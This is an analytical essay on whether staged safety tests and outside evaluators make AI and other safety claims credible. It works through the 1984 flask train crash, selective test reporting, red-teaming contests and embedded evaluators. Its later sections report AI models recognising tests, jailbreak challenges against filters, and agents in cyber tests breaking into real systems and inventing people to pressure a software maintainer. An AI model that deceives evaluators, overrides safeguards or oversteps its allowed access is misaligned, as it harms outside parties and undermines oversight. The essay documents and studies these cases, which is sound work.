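Nobody seems to have measured whether the crash reassured the public. The accounts by engineers, journalists and historians don't mention surveys of public opinion before and after it. The Board was satisfied, and called its commemorative booklet *The CEGB Proves its Point*. The National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit* describes the archive that now holds the booklet. Nine years after the crash, *Commercial Motor* reported that "the critics remained unconvinced" and that campaigners had become more concerned about convoys carrying nuclear weapons.

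In October 1984, Lord Dunleath asked in the House of Lords whether the £1.6 million spent on the crash was well spent at a time of high unemployment. The government minister said it was, because moving spent fuel was an essential part of a programme that earned revenue (Hansard, 1984). That is a reason to transport fuel safely, but he gave no evidence that the crash had persuaded anyone that the Board transported it safely.

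The critics' reaction is a poor guide to everyone else's, because committed opponents were the least likely to change their minds. Viewers with no strong opinion may well have found the crash reassuring. Others may have learned from it that trains carried spent nuclear fuel through their town, and started to worry. Later polls can't separate these effects, because the Chernobyl disaster changed opinions about nuclear power less than two years after the crash.

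Even viewers who were convinced that the flasks were safe had little reason to trust the nuclear industry more in general. One objector told The Railway Magazine that it was no use proving that the fuel was safe on its journey if Sellafield then let radioactive material leak into the sea. The magazine thought this was a good point but unrelated to the crash. However, the Board wanted the crash to show partly that people should rely on the nuclear industry, and the objection was very relevant to that.

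### The jet fuel that burned

Less than five months after the train crash, American officials staged a crash of their own with an aeroplane, and it went wrong. When a crash tears open an aeroplane's fuel tanks, the fuel can spray out as a fine mist that ignites easily, and the fire may kill people who survived the impact. The chemical company ICI made an additive that stopped kerosene from forming this mist. It had worked well in smaller tests, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was considering requiring airlines to use it.

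On 1 December 1984, the FAA and NASA crashed an empty Boeing 720 by remote control in the Californian desert. The aeroplane was meant to slide along the ground with its wheels up while steel blades cut open its wings and released the treated fuel. Instead it came down crookedly, one of the blades cut into an engine, and a fireball surrounded the aircraft. Firefighters needed more than an hour to put out the fire.

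Experts disagreed about whether the additive had worked, although anyone watching would have concluded that it hadn't. Its defenders, whose case Collins and Pinch describe, argued that the blade had hit the engine in a way that would hardly ever happen in a real crash. They also pointed out that the first fireball soon died down, and thought that ordinary kerosene would have burned much worse. Nobody could check this, because nobody had crashed an identical aeroplane with ordinary fuel. The FAA never required the additive.

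Like Greenpeace, the additive's defenders argued that the test conditions explained the result. Greenpeace said the flask had passed because the conditions were too easy, and the additive's defenders said the fuel had failed because the conditions were too hard. Either could be right, but the organisers of both crashes chose conditions they hoped would produce a success, so a failure is harder to dismiss than a pass. The desert crash was good evidence that the additive wouldn't prevent a fire in every accident, but much weaker evidence about whether it would save lives on average, which is what the FAA needed to know.

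### How much a pass should change someone's mind

How much a passed test proves depends on how hard the test is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that a system is safe, and that safe systems pass a company's test 98% of the time. If the test is easy, unsafe systems might pass it 80% of the time.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 700 are safe, and 686 of those pass. Of the 300 unsafe ones, 240 pass. So 686 of the 926 systems that pass are safe, and the viewer's belief should rise from 70% to only 74%. A harder test may look no more impressive to her, but if unsafe systems pass it only 20% of the time, then only 60 of them pass, and her belief should rise to 686/746, or about 92%.

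Now suppose that the company can take the harder test up to five times in private and show the public only the first pass. The chance that an unsafe system fails all five times is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

so about 67% of unsafe systems, or 202 of the 300, will give the company a pass to show. Practically all the safe ones will too. The viewer's belief should then rise only to 700/902, or about 78%. By hiding its failures, the company has turned a hard test into one that is only slightly better than the easy one.

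| What the company shows | Unsafe systems that would give this result | Belief that the system is safe (70% before) |
|---|---|---|
| A pass on the easy test | 80% | 74% |
| A pass on the hard test, first try | 20% | 92% |
| A pass on the hard test, chosen from up to five tries | 67% | 78% |
| A failure on the easy test | 20% | 19% |
| A failure on the hard test, first try | 80% | 6% |

A failed test is much stronger evidence than a pass, because safe systems rarely fail. Companies therefore have a strong motive to rehearse in private, as the Board did with its model trains.

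The viewer usually doesn't know whether the company hid anything. If she thinks it equally likely that the pass was the first try or the best of five, her belief should rise to about 84%. This hurts an honest company, whose pass would justify 92% if people could tell that it tried only once.

With the same numbers, a demonstration can also backfire. Suppose the viewer took the pass at face value and became 92% confident in the system, then learned that the company was hiding its failures. If she infers nothing else from this, her confidence should fall to 78%, which is still above the 70% she started with. But she may reasonably think that companies with unsafe systems are more likely to hide failures. If they are three times as likely to do so, her confidence should fall to about 54%, which is lower than if the company had never shown her the test.

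These calculations assume that each try is independent and that "safe" is a single property. The train crash at Old Dalby shows why the second simplification matters. A flask that couldn't survive the crash would probably have burst, so the pass was strong evidence of crash resistance. But flasks that would fail in a long fire would have passed about as often as those that would survive one, so the test should have changed a viewer's beliefs about fire very little.

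### Edited demonstrations of AI

Technology companies have sometimes shown the public a success without the failures that came before it. In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a car traveling through the streets near its California headquarters. The opening text said that the car was driving itself and that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

In January 2023, Reuters reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's driver-assistance software, had testified about how the video was made. The car followed a route that Tesla had mapped in advance in three dimensions, and drivers had taken control during practice runs. The car also hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to show that it could park itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what customers could buy at the time. He was testifying in a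 lawsuit brought by the family of a man who died in 2018 while his Tesla was steering itself.

Tesla's video was much like a company showing the best of its five tries. It proved that the car could complete that route at least once, but a customer deciding whether to take her eyes off the road needed to know how often the car would fail on a route nobody had prepared.

In December 2023, Google released a video in which its new Gemini model seemed to watch a man's hands and talk with him as he drew pictures and played games. Google said in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. It told journalists that it had given the model still images and written prompts, and a Google blog post showed some of these inputs. In the video, the model recognises rock, paper, scissors as the man makes the gestures, but in the blog post it gets pictures of all three gestures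 together and a hint that it is a game.

The answers were real, so Google could say it hadn't invented anything. But the hint made the task much easier, and a much less capable model might also have passed. Tesla, by contrast, mostly hid the number of tries. Both videos advertised what a product could do, but Tesla's also implied that people could rely on the car for their safety.

A company can do something similar with a real safety test by choosing which examples to publish after seeing the results. For instance, readers of the examples OpenAI published with GPT-4 couldn't tell how many other requests the company had tried, and an unsafe model could probably have produced a few good refusals too.

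### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a flask, some machines behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A dirty car would pass the test almost as often as a clean one, so a pass was very weak evidence that a car was clean, even though the regulators had chosen the test conditions.

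AI models create a similar problem even when nobody programs them to cheat. They learn from huge amounts of text, some of it about AI testing, and may treat an artificial situation differently from a real one. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The institute had replayed a scenario in which one of Anthropic's Claude models had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but more often said they were being tested.

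One explanation is that the newer models are better behaved. Another is that they are better at recognising tests and would behave worse if they took the situation to be real. The results also fit a mixture of the two, and a model can mention that it is in a test without acting differently because of it. Researchers can investigate by making the scenario more realistic, or by comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't.

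If half of all unsafe models recognised the hard test in the earlier example and always behaved well in it, the share of unsafe models that passed would rise from 20% to 60%. A pass would then raise the viewer's belief that the model is safe to 79% instead of 92%. A company could therefore run the test only once, hide nothing, and still give people too much confidence in its model.

Staged tests are especially prone to this problem because a scenario that the public can easily follow may also be easy for a model to recognise as a test. A company could make the test harder to recognise by keeping the details secret, but then the public would see less of it.

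### One success and consistent success

Even a model that doesn't recognise a test may pass it once and fail the next time. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The average for the five best models fell to 86% when the researchers counted a question as correct only if a model got it right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants.

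A stricter way of counting raised the failure rate from about 3% to 14%. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and leave out its worst. A company can reasonably report the best performance to show what its model can do, but for safety, people need to know about the worst, because a model that usually refuses to help with a weapon is still unsafe if it sometimes agrees.

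The exam results show that scoring models on a single try at each question can make even the best ones look much more dependable than they are. They don't show how consistently models refuse dangerous requests, because the questions weren't about safety and most of the wrong answers came from trouble with images.

A single pass says surprisingly little about how often a system fails. If a system passes n independent tests in a row, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with the results, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is given by

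(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system passes a single test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 95%, so a system that fails nineteen times in twenty could have produced the result. After 300 passes without a failure, the limit is about 1%. Lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 passes, and a chatbot that failed at that rate while answering millions of questions a day would still fail thousands of times a day.

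The Board didn't need to crash 3,000 trains, because its engineers understood how steel bends and had checked their predictions against flasks of four sizes. Blythe and colleagues found that results from the scale models carried over well to the full-size flask, with some exceptions, such as welded structures that tore. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting from a few tests how an AI model will respond to new requests. A slightly different wording can change the response, and the company may replace the model within months. The case for an AI model's safety therefore depends more on a staged test than the case for the flask did, but the test is weaker evidence.

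An AI company could make its tests more informative by announcing the conditions, the number of tries and the standard for passing before it starts, then publishing every result, including those from reworded requests. The Board did part of this when it gave its guests written predictions before the train set off. But people would still have to trust that the company hadn't already run the same test in private.

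## Whether outside testers make a safety claim credible

Having outsiders run the tests is an obvious way to stop a company from hiding its failures. Supporters think a safety claim becomes credible once people with no stake in it have tried to prove it wrong. Critics reply that the company still chooses the testers, decides what they may examine and controls part of what they publish, so it may gain more from their reputation than the public gains from their work. Whether outside testing adds credibility may depend on the arrangement, since outside testers include both hackers at a convention and evaluators with desks inside Anthropic.

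### The DEF CON contest

In August 2023 eight AI companies (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI) let the public attack their language models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House science office, called it the first public assessment of its kind. The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, says 2,244 people took part.

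Each participant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. ITPro Today reported that they tried, among other things, to make the chatbots produce political misinformation, show bias against particular groups, reveal secrets or claim to be sentient. If everyone used one full session, the contest came to about 1,900 hours of testing, or a little over 230 hours per model.

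The organisers published their findings in April 2024. Judges had accepted 76% of the submitted attempts to make the chatbots produce faulty arithmetic, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. These figures don't show how often the chatbots made such mistakes in ordinary use, because participants were trying to cause them and chose which conversations to submit.

The organisers also didn't say which company's model had given which answers, so the company with the worst model got as much credit for taking part as the company with the best. The contest showed that chatbots in general had many weaknesses, but it didn't help anyone decide whether to trust Google more than Meta.

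The findings appeared about eight months after the contest, when several of the companies had already released newer models. Security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it, but 90 days is a common limit.

Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University discussed the event in a 2024 paper on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". But according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), researchers at Humane Intelligence, which helped organise the contest, said it covered only text and couldn't replace other safeguards. The criticism therefore applies better to the companies, which could say they had opened their models to thousands of hackers without anyone learning how each company's model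 performed.

The next year's contest had a different design. One of its winners wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the organisers now wanted participants to find major flaws in a model, not just one-off tricks.

### Anthropic's paid challenge

Anthropic's open test in February 2025 was much more concentrated. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get past the filters on one version of Claude, about twice the total time participants spent in the DEF CON contest. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days after it opened, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a single method.

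Four people passed all eight levels, and one of them used a single method throughout. Anthropic published the outcome and paid $55,000 in total.

Before the public challenge, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version of the filters, for rewards of up to $15,000, and nobody found a method that worked on every question. But that version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic changed it, and the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone who read only about the earlier test would probably have thought the filters were stronger than the public found them to be a few days later.

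Some experienced attackers complained on social media that Anthropic wanted free work from them and would keep what it learned. The rewards partly answered the complaint about free work. Nobody seems to have measured what the wider public thought, so the challenge can't show whether losing an open test makes people trust a company less.

This test was better evidence than the DEF CON contest because the participants had more time and a reason to win, and everyone knew whose system they were attacking. But it tested only one kind of safeguard against one kind of misuse. If Claude had a tendency to deceive its own developers, for example, the participants would have had little chance of discovering it.

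### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks outside testers need to see much more than the finished product. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before the model was finished, so testing the final version couldn't have caught it. A model can also do damage inside a company before its release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if people accept this argument, but the break-in is a good example of the problem the paper describes.

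In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator that month. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave.

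Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a set of voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
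|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tester? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Each company hires its own |
| What can they see? | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | The newest models and their safeguards | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor | The agreed deadlines don't cover this |
| Who can block or delay publication? | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can redact some kinds of information | No standards yet for what evaluators must report | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays | The agreed deadlines don't cover this |
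| Who pays? | METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models | Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs | The company that hires the auditor |

The accord is the vaguest of these. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor in December and giving it very little to do.

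### What the evaluators can see

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

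Transluce agrees with part of this criticism in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks, its staff will have access to a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning, and to many transcripts from earlier tests. Transluce says this is more than outside evaluators have generally had but "not comparable" to an employee's access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests, including any that OpenAI refuses.

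Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee mentions that OpenAI skipped a test, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no other proof, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Employees may also be cautious about what they say, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

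Goodfire's work is different again, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked much like contract work. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in four credible organisations, but thought the arrangement clearly fell short of Altman's promise.

More access isn't enough if evaluators don't know what to look for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. An evaluator who tests only the model may also miss what it can do when a company connects it to other software.

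### What the evaluators can publish

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't.

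Anthropic's reason is plausible, since the same details that would let a reader check METR's conclusions might also help a competitor. But a reader who can't see the evidence has to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is more trustworthy on this subject.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to be a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through another organisation, to a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, though he admits he can't prove that anyone intended the money to reach METR.

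Anthropic has explained the arrangement by comparing it to the work of bank examiners. His best point is that a bank can't send an examiner home, because the examiner works for the government, while Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked.

METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for funding. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it does need access, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies shaped the exercise.

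METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that a section of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the published version. METR's staff also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

Criticism from a dependent evaluator can be strong evidence even when its approval is weak evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An independent evaluator would approve 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A dependent evaluator that worries about losing access would approve 95% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones.

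| The reader learns that | Belief that the model is safe (50% before) |
|---|---|
| the independent evaluator approves | 90% |
| the worried evaluator approves | 58% |
| the independent evaluator objects | 10% |
| the worried evaluator objects | 14% |

Readers learn little from the worried evaluator's approval, but its objection should alarm them almost as much as an independent evaluator's would. So even someone who accepts everything Gyges writes about METR should take METR's criticism of Anthropic seriously, and give much less weight to any later finding by METR that nothing is wrong.

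### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its outside evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said the money should come from a shared fund or a government, neither of which was available. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is a customer and a contractor as well as an evaluator.

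Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year. Even all of Anthropic's billion would be only about 0.3% of its income, so it could afford to lose the contract. But the people who run the contract might be less willing to lose it. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and Andersen still approved accounts that turned out to be badly false.

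There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid matters, although it comes from Indian factories. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 of these factories and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did.

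For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and their plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Repeating the measurements would also be harder for AI, because a model's safety is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. But AI companies could use random assignment and a central fund, and none of the arrangements of late 2026 uses either.

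A government could also do the testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates some companies' models, as ABC News reports. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

### Whether people can tell a good audit from a bad one

In a 2023 survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland, 75% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as independent certification and monitoring. But this is easy to agree with, and people aren't always good at predicting what will change their minds.

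Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, chosen to match the census, about imagined uses of AI with low or high stakes. A certification label increased trust in the AI and willingness to use it in both cases. It eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well the AI worked. But the participants judged short descriptions in which the label was hard to overlook. The researchers also tested only one label, so the study can't show whether a weaker one would have worked as well.

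Research on website privacy seals gives some reason to doubt that outside testers make a safety claim credible. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that about 5.4% of sites with a seal from a company called TRUSTe were untrustworthy by an independent measure, compared with 2.5% of the other sites in his sample. He attributed this to the seal being easy to get and dubious sites having the most to gain from it. In 2014 TRUSTe settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that, in more than 1,000 cases, it had let sites keep the seal without the yearly checks it promised.

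A privacy seal doesn't always influence people. In a field experiment by Kai-Lung Hui and colleagues (2007), more people gave a website their personal information when it had a privacy statement, but not when it had a privacy seal.

None of this directly tests whether people can tell strong AI audits from weak ones. Researchers could describe the same AI system to everyone, but tell some people that the company chose and paid the auditor, and others that the auditor had full access and public funding. If both groups trusted the system equally, companies would have little reason to agree to the stronger audit.

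Americans don't agree on who should check AI safety. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an online survey of 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026. The most popular choice, at 23%, was a federal agency like the one that approves medicines. Another 18% chose a coalition of AI industry leaders, 13% chose an international board of industry experts, and 20% weren't sure. The summary attributes the 23% to people who use AI every day, but this must be a mistake, because 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition.

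In the same survey, 55% said that slowing AI development would increase their trust in AI models, as did 72% of daily users. The sample wasn't random, so its margin of error is unknown, but probably no overseer has majority support. A company that hires a respected auditor therefore can't assume that most people will consider that auditor the right choice.

### Waymo's crash data

People don't need to trust an auditor if they can do the calculations themselves. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes how many miles its cars have driven without a human driver and a list of their crashes. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has also required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Anyone can check Waymo's list against those reports, calculate the number of crashes per mile and compare it with the rate for a group of human drivers they choose themselves.

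By June 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculated that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 80% fewer crashes causing any injury. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analysed the published data and wrote in *The New York Times* that the results were strong enough to treat as a public health breakthrough.

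The insurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The comparison is useful because insurers count claims differently from regulators, but several of the study's authors worked for Waymo, so it is only partly an outside analysis.

One objection is that the crash figures for human drivers are uncertain. Many people never report minor crashes to the police, and Waymo's comparison adjusts for a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. A sceptic can remove that adjustment and publish the result without Waymo's cooperation or permission. If Waymo has 20 injury crashes for every 100 that humans have, and only 68 of those 100 appear in police records, Waymo still has 71% fewer (20/68 is about 0.29).

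Other objections are harder to answer with the same data. Most of the miles came from city streets in places with mild weather, so they provide little evidence about driving in snow. There are also too few miles to settle whether the cars prevent deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Waymo would need more miles than that because its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, though other drivers appear to have caused them.

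Some dangers don't show up as crashes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after a school district in Austin, Texas, complained that the company's cars had driven past stopped school buses about twenty times. The cars hadn't hit any children, so injury figures alone would not have revealed the problem. The school district didn't need Waymo's cooperation to find it because its buses had cameras.

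The data also depend on honest reporting. Another robotaxi company, Cruise, withheld footage of a crash from regulators in 2023. But a crash on a public street usually leaves witnesses and a police report, so omitting one from the data is risky. An AI company could more easily omit a bad conversation or a failure inside its own offices. Nobody has agreed, either, on what chatbot failure would be equivalent to a crash or which human performance to compare a chatbot with.

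Even so, good public data don't guarantee public trust. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association found that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier. The question covered self-driving cars in general, including those of companies that publish much less than Waymo, and most respondents had probably never looked at any company's crash data.

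## Whether admitting faults earns or costs trust

Waymo has to report its crashes, but an AI company that finds a fault through its own testing can often choose whether to disclose it. Research on persuasion suggests that it should, because bad news does less harm when people hear it first from whoever is responsible. Research on risk, however, suggests that bad news destroys trust faster than good news builds it, so a company that keeps reporting its own faults will lose trust even if people believe its reports.

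The two bodies of research could both be right, because they make different comparisons. Persuasion research compares admitting a fault with being caught, while risk research compares bad news with good. A company with an undisclosed fault may care more about a third comparison, between admitting it and keeping quiet in the hope that nobody finds out.

### Stealing thunder

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic called stealing thunder. In 1993 Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it on 257 students, who read or heard one of three versions of a criminal trial. In one version nobody mentioned damaging evidence about the defendant, in another the prosecutor raised it, and in the third the defence lawyer raised it before the prosecutor could. The evidence did significantly less harm when the defence raised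 it first. A civil trial with 148 students gave the same result, and the researchers' analysis suggested that jurors found a side more credible when it volunteered the bad news.

Disclosing their own bad news also seems to work for companies. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 2005 that people rated a company as more credible when it announced its own crisis than when someone else did. People who found the company more credible also thought the crisis was less severe. In three experiments published in 2014, Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe found that people thought a company more trustworthy if it disclosed its own bad news, and that companies with poor reputations gained more from doing so. The last finding is encouraging for AI companies, which few people trust.

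But the benefit may depend on people not seeing the admission as a tactic. In a later mock trial by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams, the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer explained the tactic to the jurors. Critics who call Anthropic's candour a marketing strategy are doing something similar. An admission may also attract attention. When Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper tested the tactic on journalists and journalism students, the participants rated the spokesperson as more credible but were also more interested in the story.

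Whether an apology earns trust also depends on the kind of fault. In 2004 Peter Kim and colleagues showed students a video of a job interview with an accountant who had allegedly filed an incorrect tax return for a client. The students trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial if the alleged cause was poor knowledge of the tax rules, but trusted the accountant more after a denial if the error was allegedly deliberate. People seem to think that someone can learn the tax rules but that a dishonest person will stay dishonest. An AI company's faults can be hard to classify this way, since a model may produce lies only because its developers lacked the skill to prevent them.

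Doctors' admissions of error are a closer comparison, since patients rely on doctors without being able to check their work. Kathleen Mazor and colleagues asked 958 members of an American health plan to imagine that a doctor had made a mistake in their treatment. Those who read that the doctor fully explained the mistake reported more trust and were less likely to want a new doctor than those who read that the doctor avoided the subject, but they weren't always less likely to want legal advice. All the participants knew about the mistake, whereas a real patient whose doctor says nothing may never find out. Experiments like these show that admitting a fault is usually better than having people learn of it some other way, but they don't show that it is better than keeping the fault hidden.

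### The asymmetry principle

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He asked 103 students to imagine 45 pieces of news about a large nuclear power plant in their community. The students said whether each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and how strongly, from 1 (very small impact) to 7 (very powerful). The news items included a year without any reported safety problems and a discovery that officials had covered up a potential problem.

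The students were far more likely to give a 7 to bad news than to good. The only good news that had much effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have legal authority to shut it down. Inviting the public to tour the plant, as British Nuclear Fuels did at Sellafield, had much less effect. In late 2026, no evaluator inside an AI company has anything like that board's power.

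Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. Bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often vague or is just that nothing happened. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible. People who distrust a plant avoid contact with its managers, so they have few chances to learn that they were wrong.

Some asymmetry between losing and gaining trust is also reasonable, for the same reason that a failed test is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful plant has a 95% chance of getting through a year without a serious problem and a careless one has an 80% chance. A clean year then multiplies the odds that the plant is careful by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. A year with a problem multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. Eight clean years multiply the odds by about 4, so it takes about eight to make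 up for one bad year.

Slovic's experiment exaggerates the asymmetry if the bad events on the list were bigger than the good ones, as a cover-up is more dramatic than a quiet year. In 2005 Mathew White and Richard Eiser separated news of specific events from news of general policies, and compared nuclear power with the pharmaceutical industry. The asymmetry was clearer for events than for policies, and clearer for nuclear power than for the pharmaceutical industry.

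Prior attitudes also affect trust. In an earlier study with other colleagues, White found that people trust a message about a hazard more when it agrees with what they already think. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about GM food and found, like Slovic, that bad events affected trust more than good ones did. But people with firm views tended to interpret the news to fit those views, and the asymmetry appeared mainly among people who hadn't made up their minds.

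These people were all predicting how they would react to hypothetical news, which is weaker evidence than a change in trust after a real event. Still, the pattern is discouraging for AI companies, because their admissions describe specific events, their improvements are often general policies, and many people have no firm view of any particular company.

This is consistent with the research on stealing thunder. An admission is bad news about the company's competence and good news about its honesty, and the asymmetry principle predicts that the bad news will weigh more. Even if self-disclosure halved the damage, the company could still end up worse off than before. An admission can also signal danger to people who hadn't known that the fault was possible.

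### Incidents in AI testing

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July 2026 it announced that some of its models had also got into real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's admission had led a rival to find faults it didn't know it had, a benefit of candour that wouldn't show up in measurements of trust.

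Two days before that announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been testing how well seven AI models could hack into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

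AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Mistakes in some of the instructions also led an agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without breaking the rules. But in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

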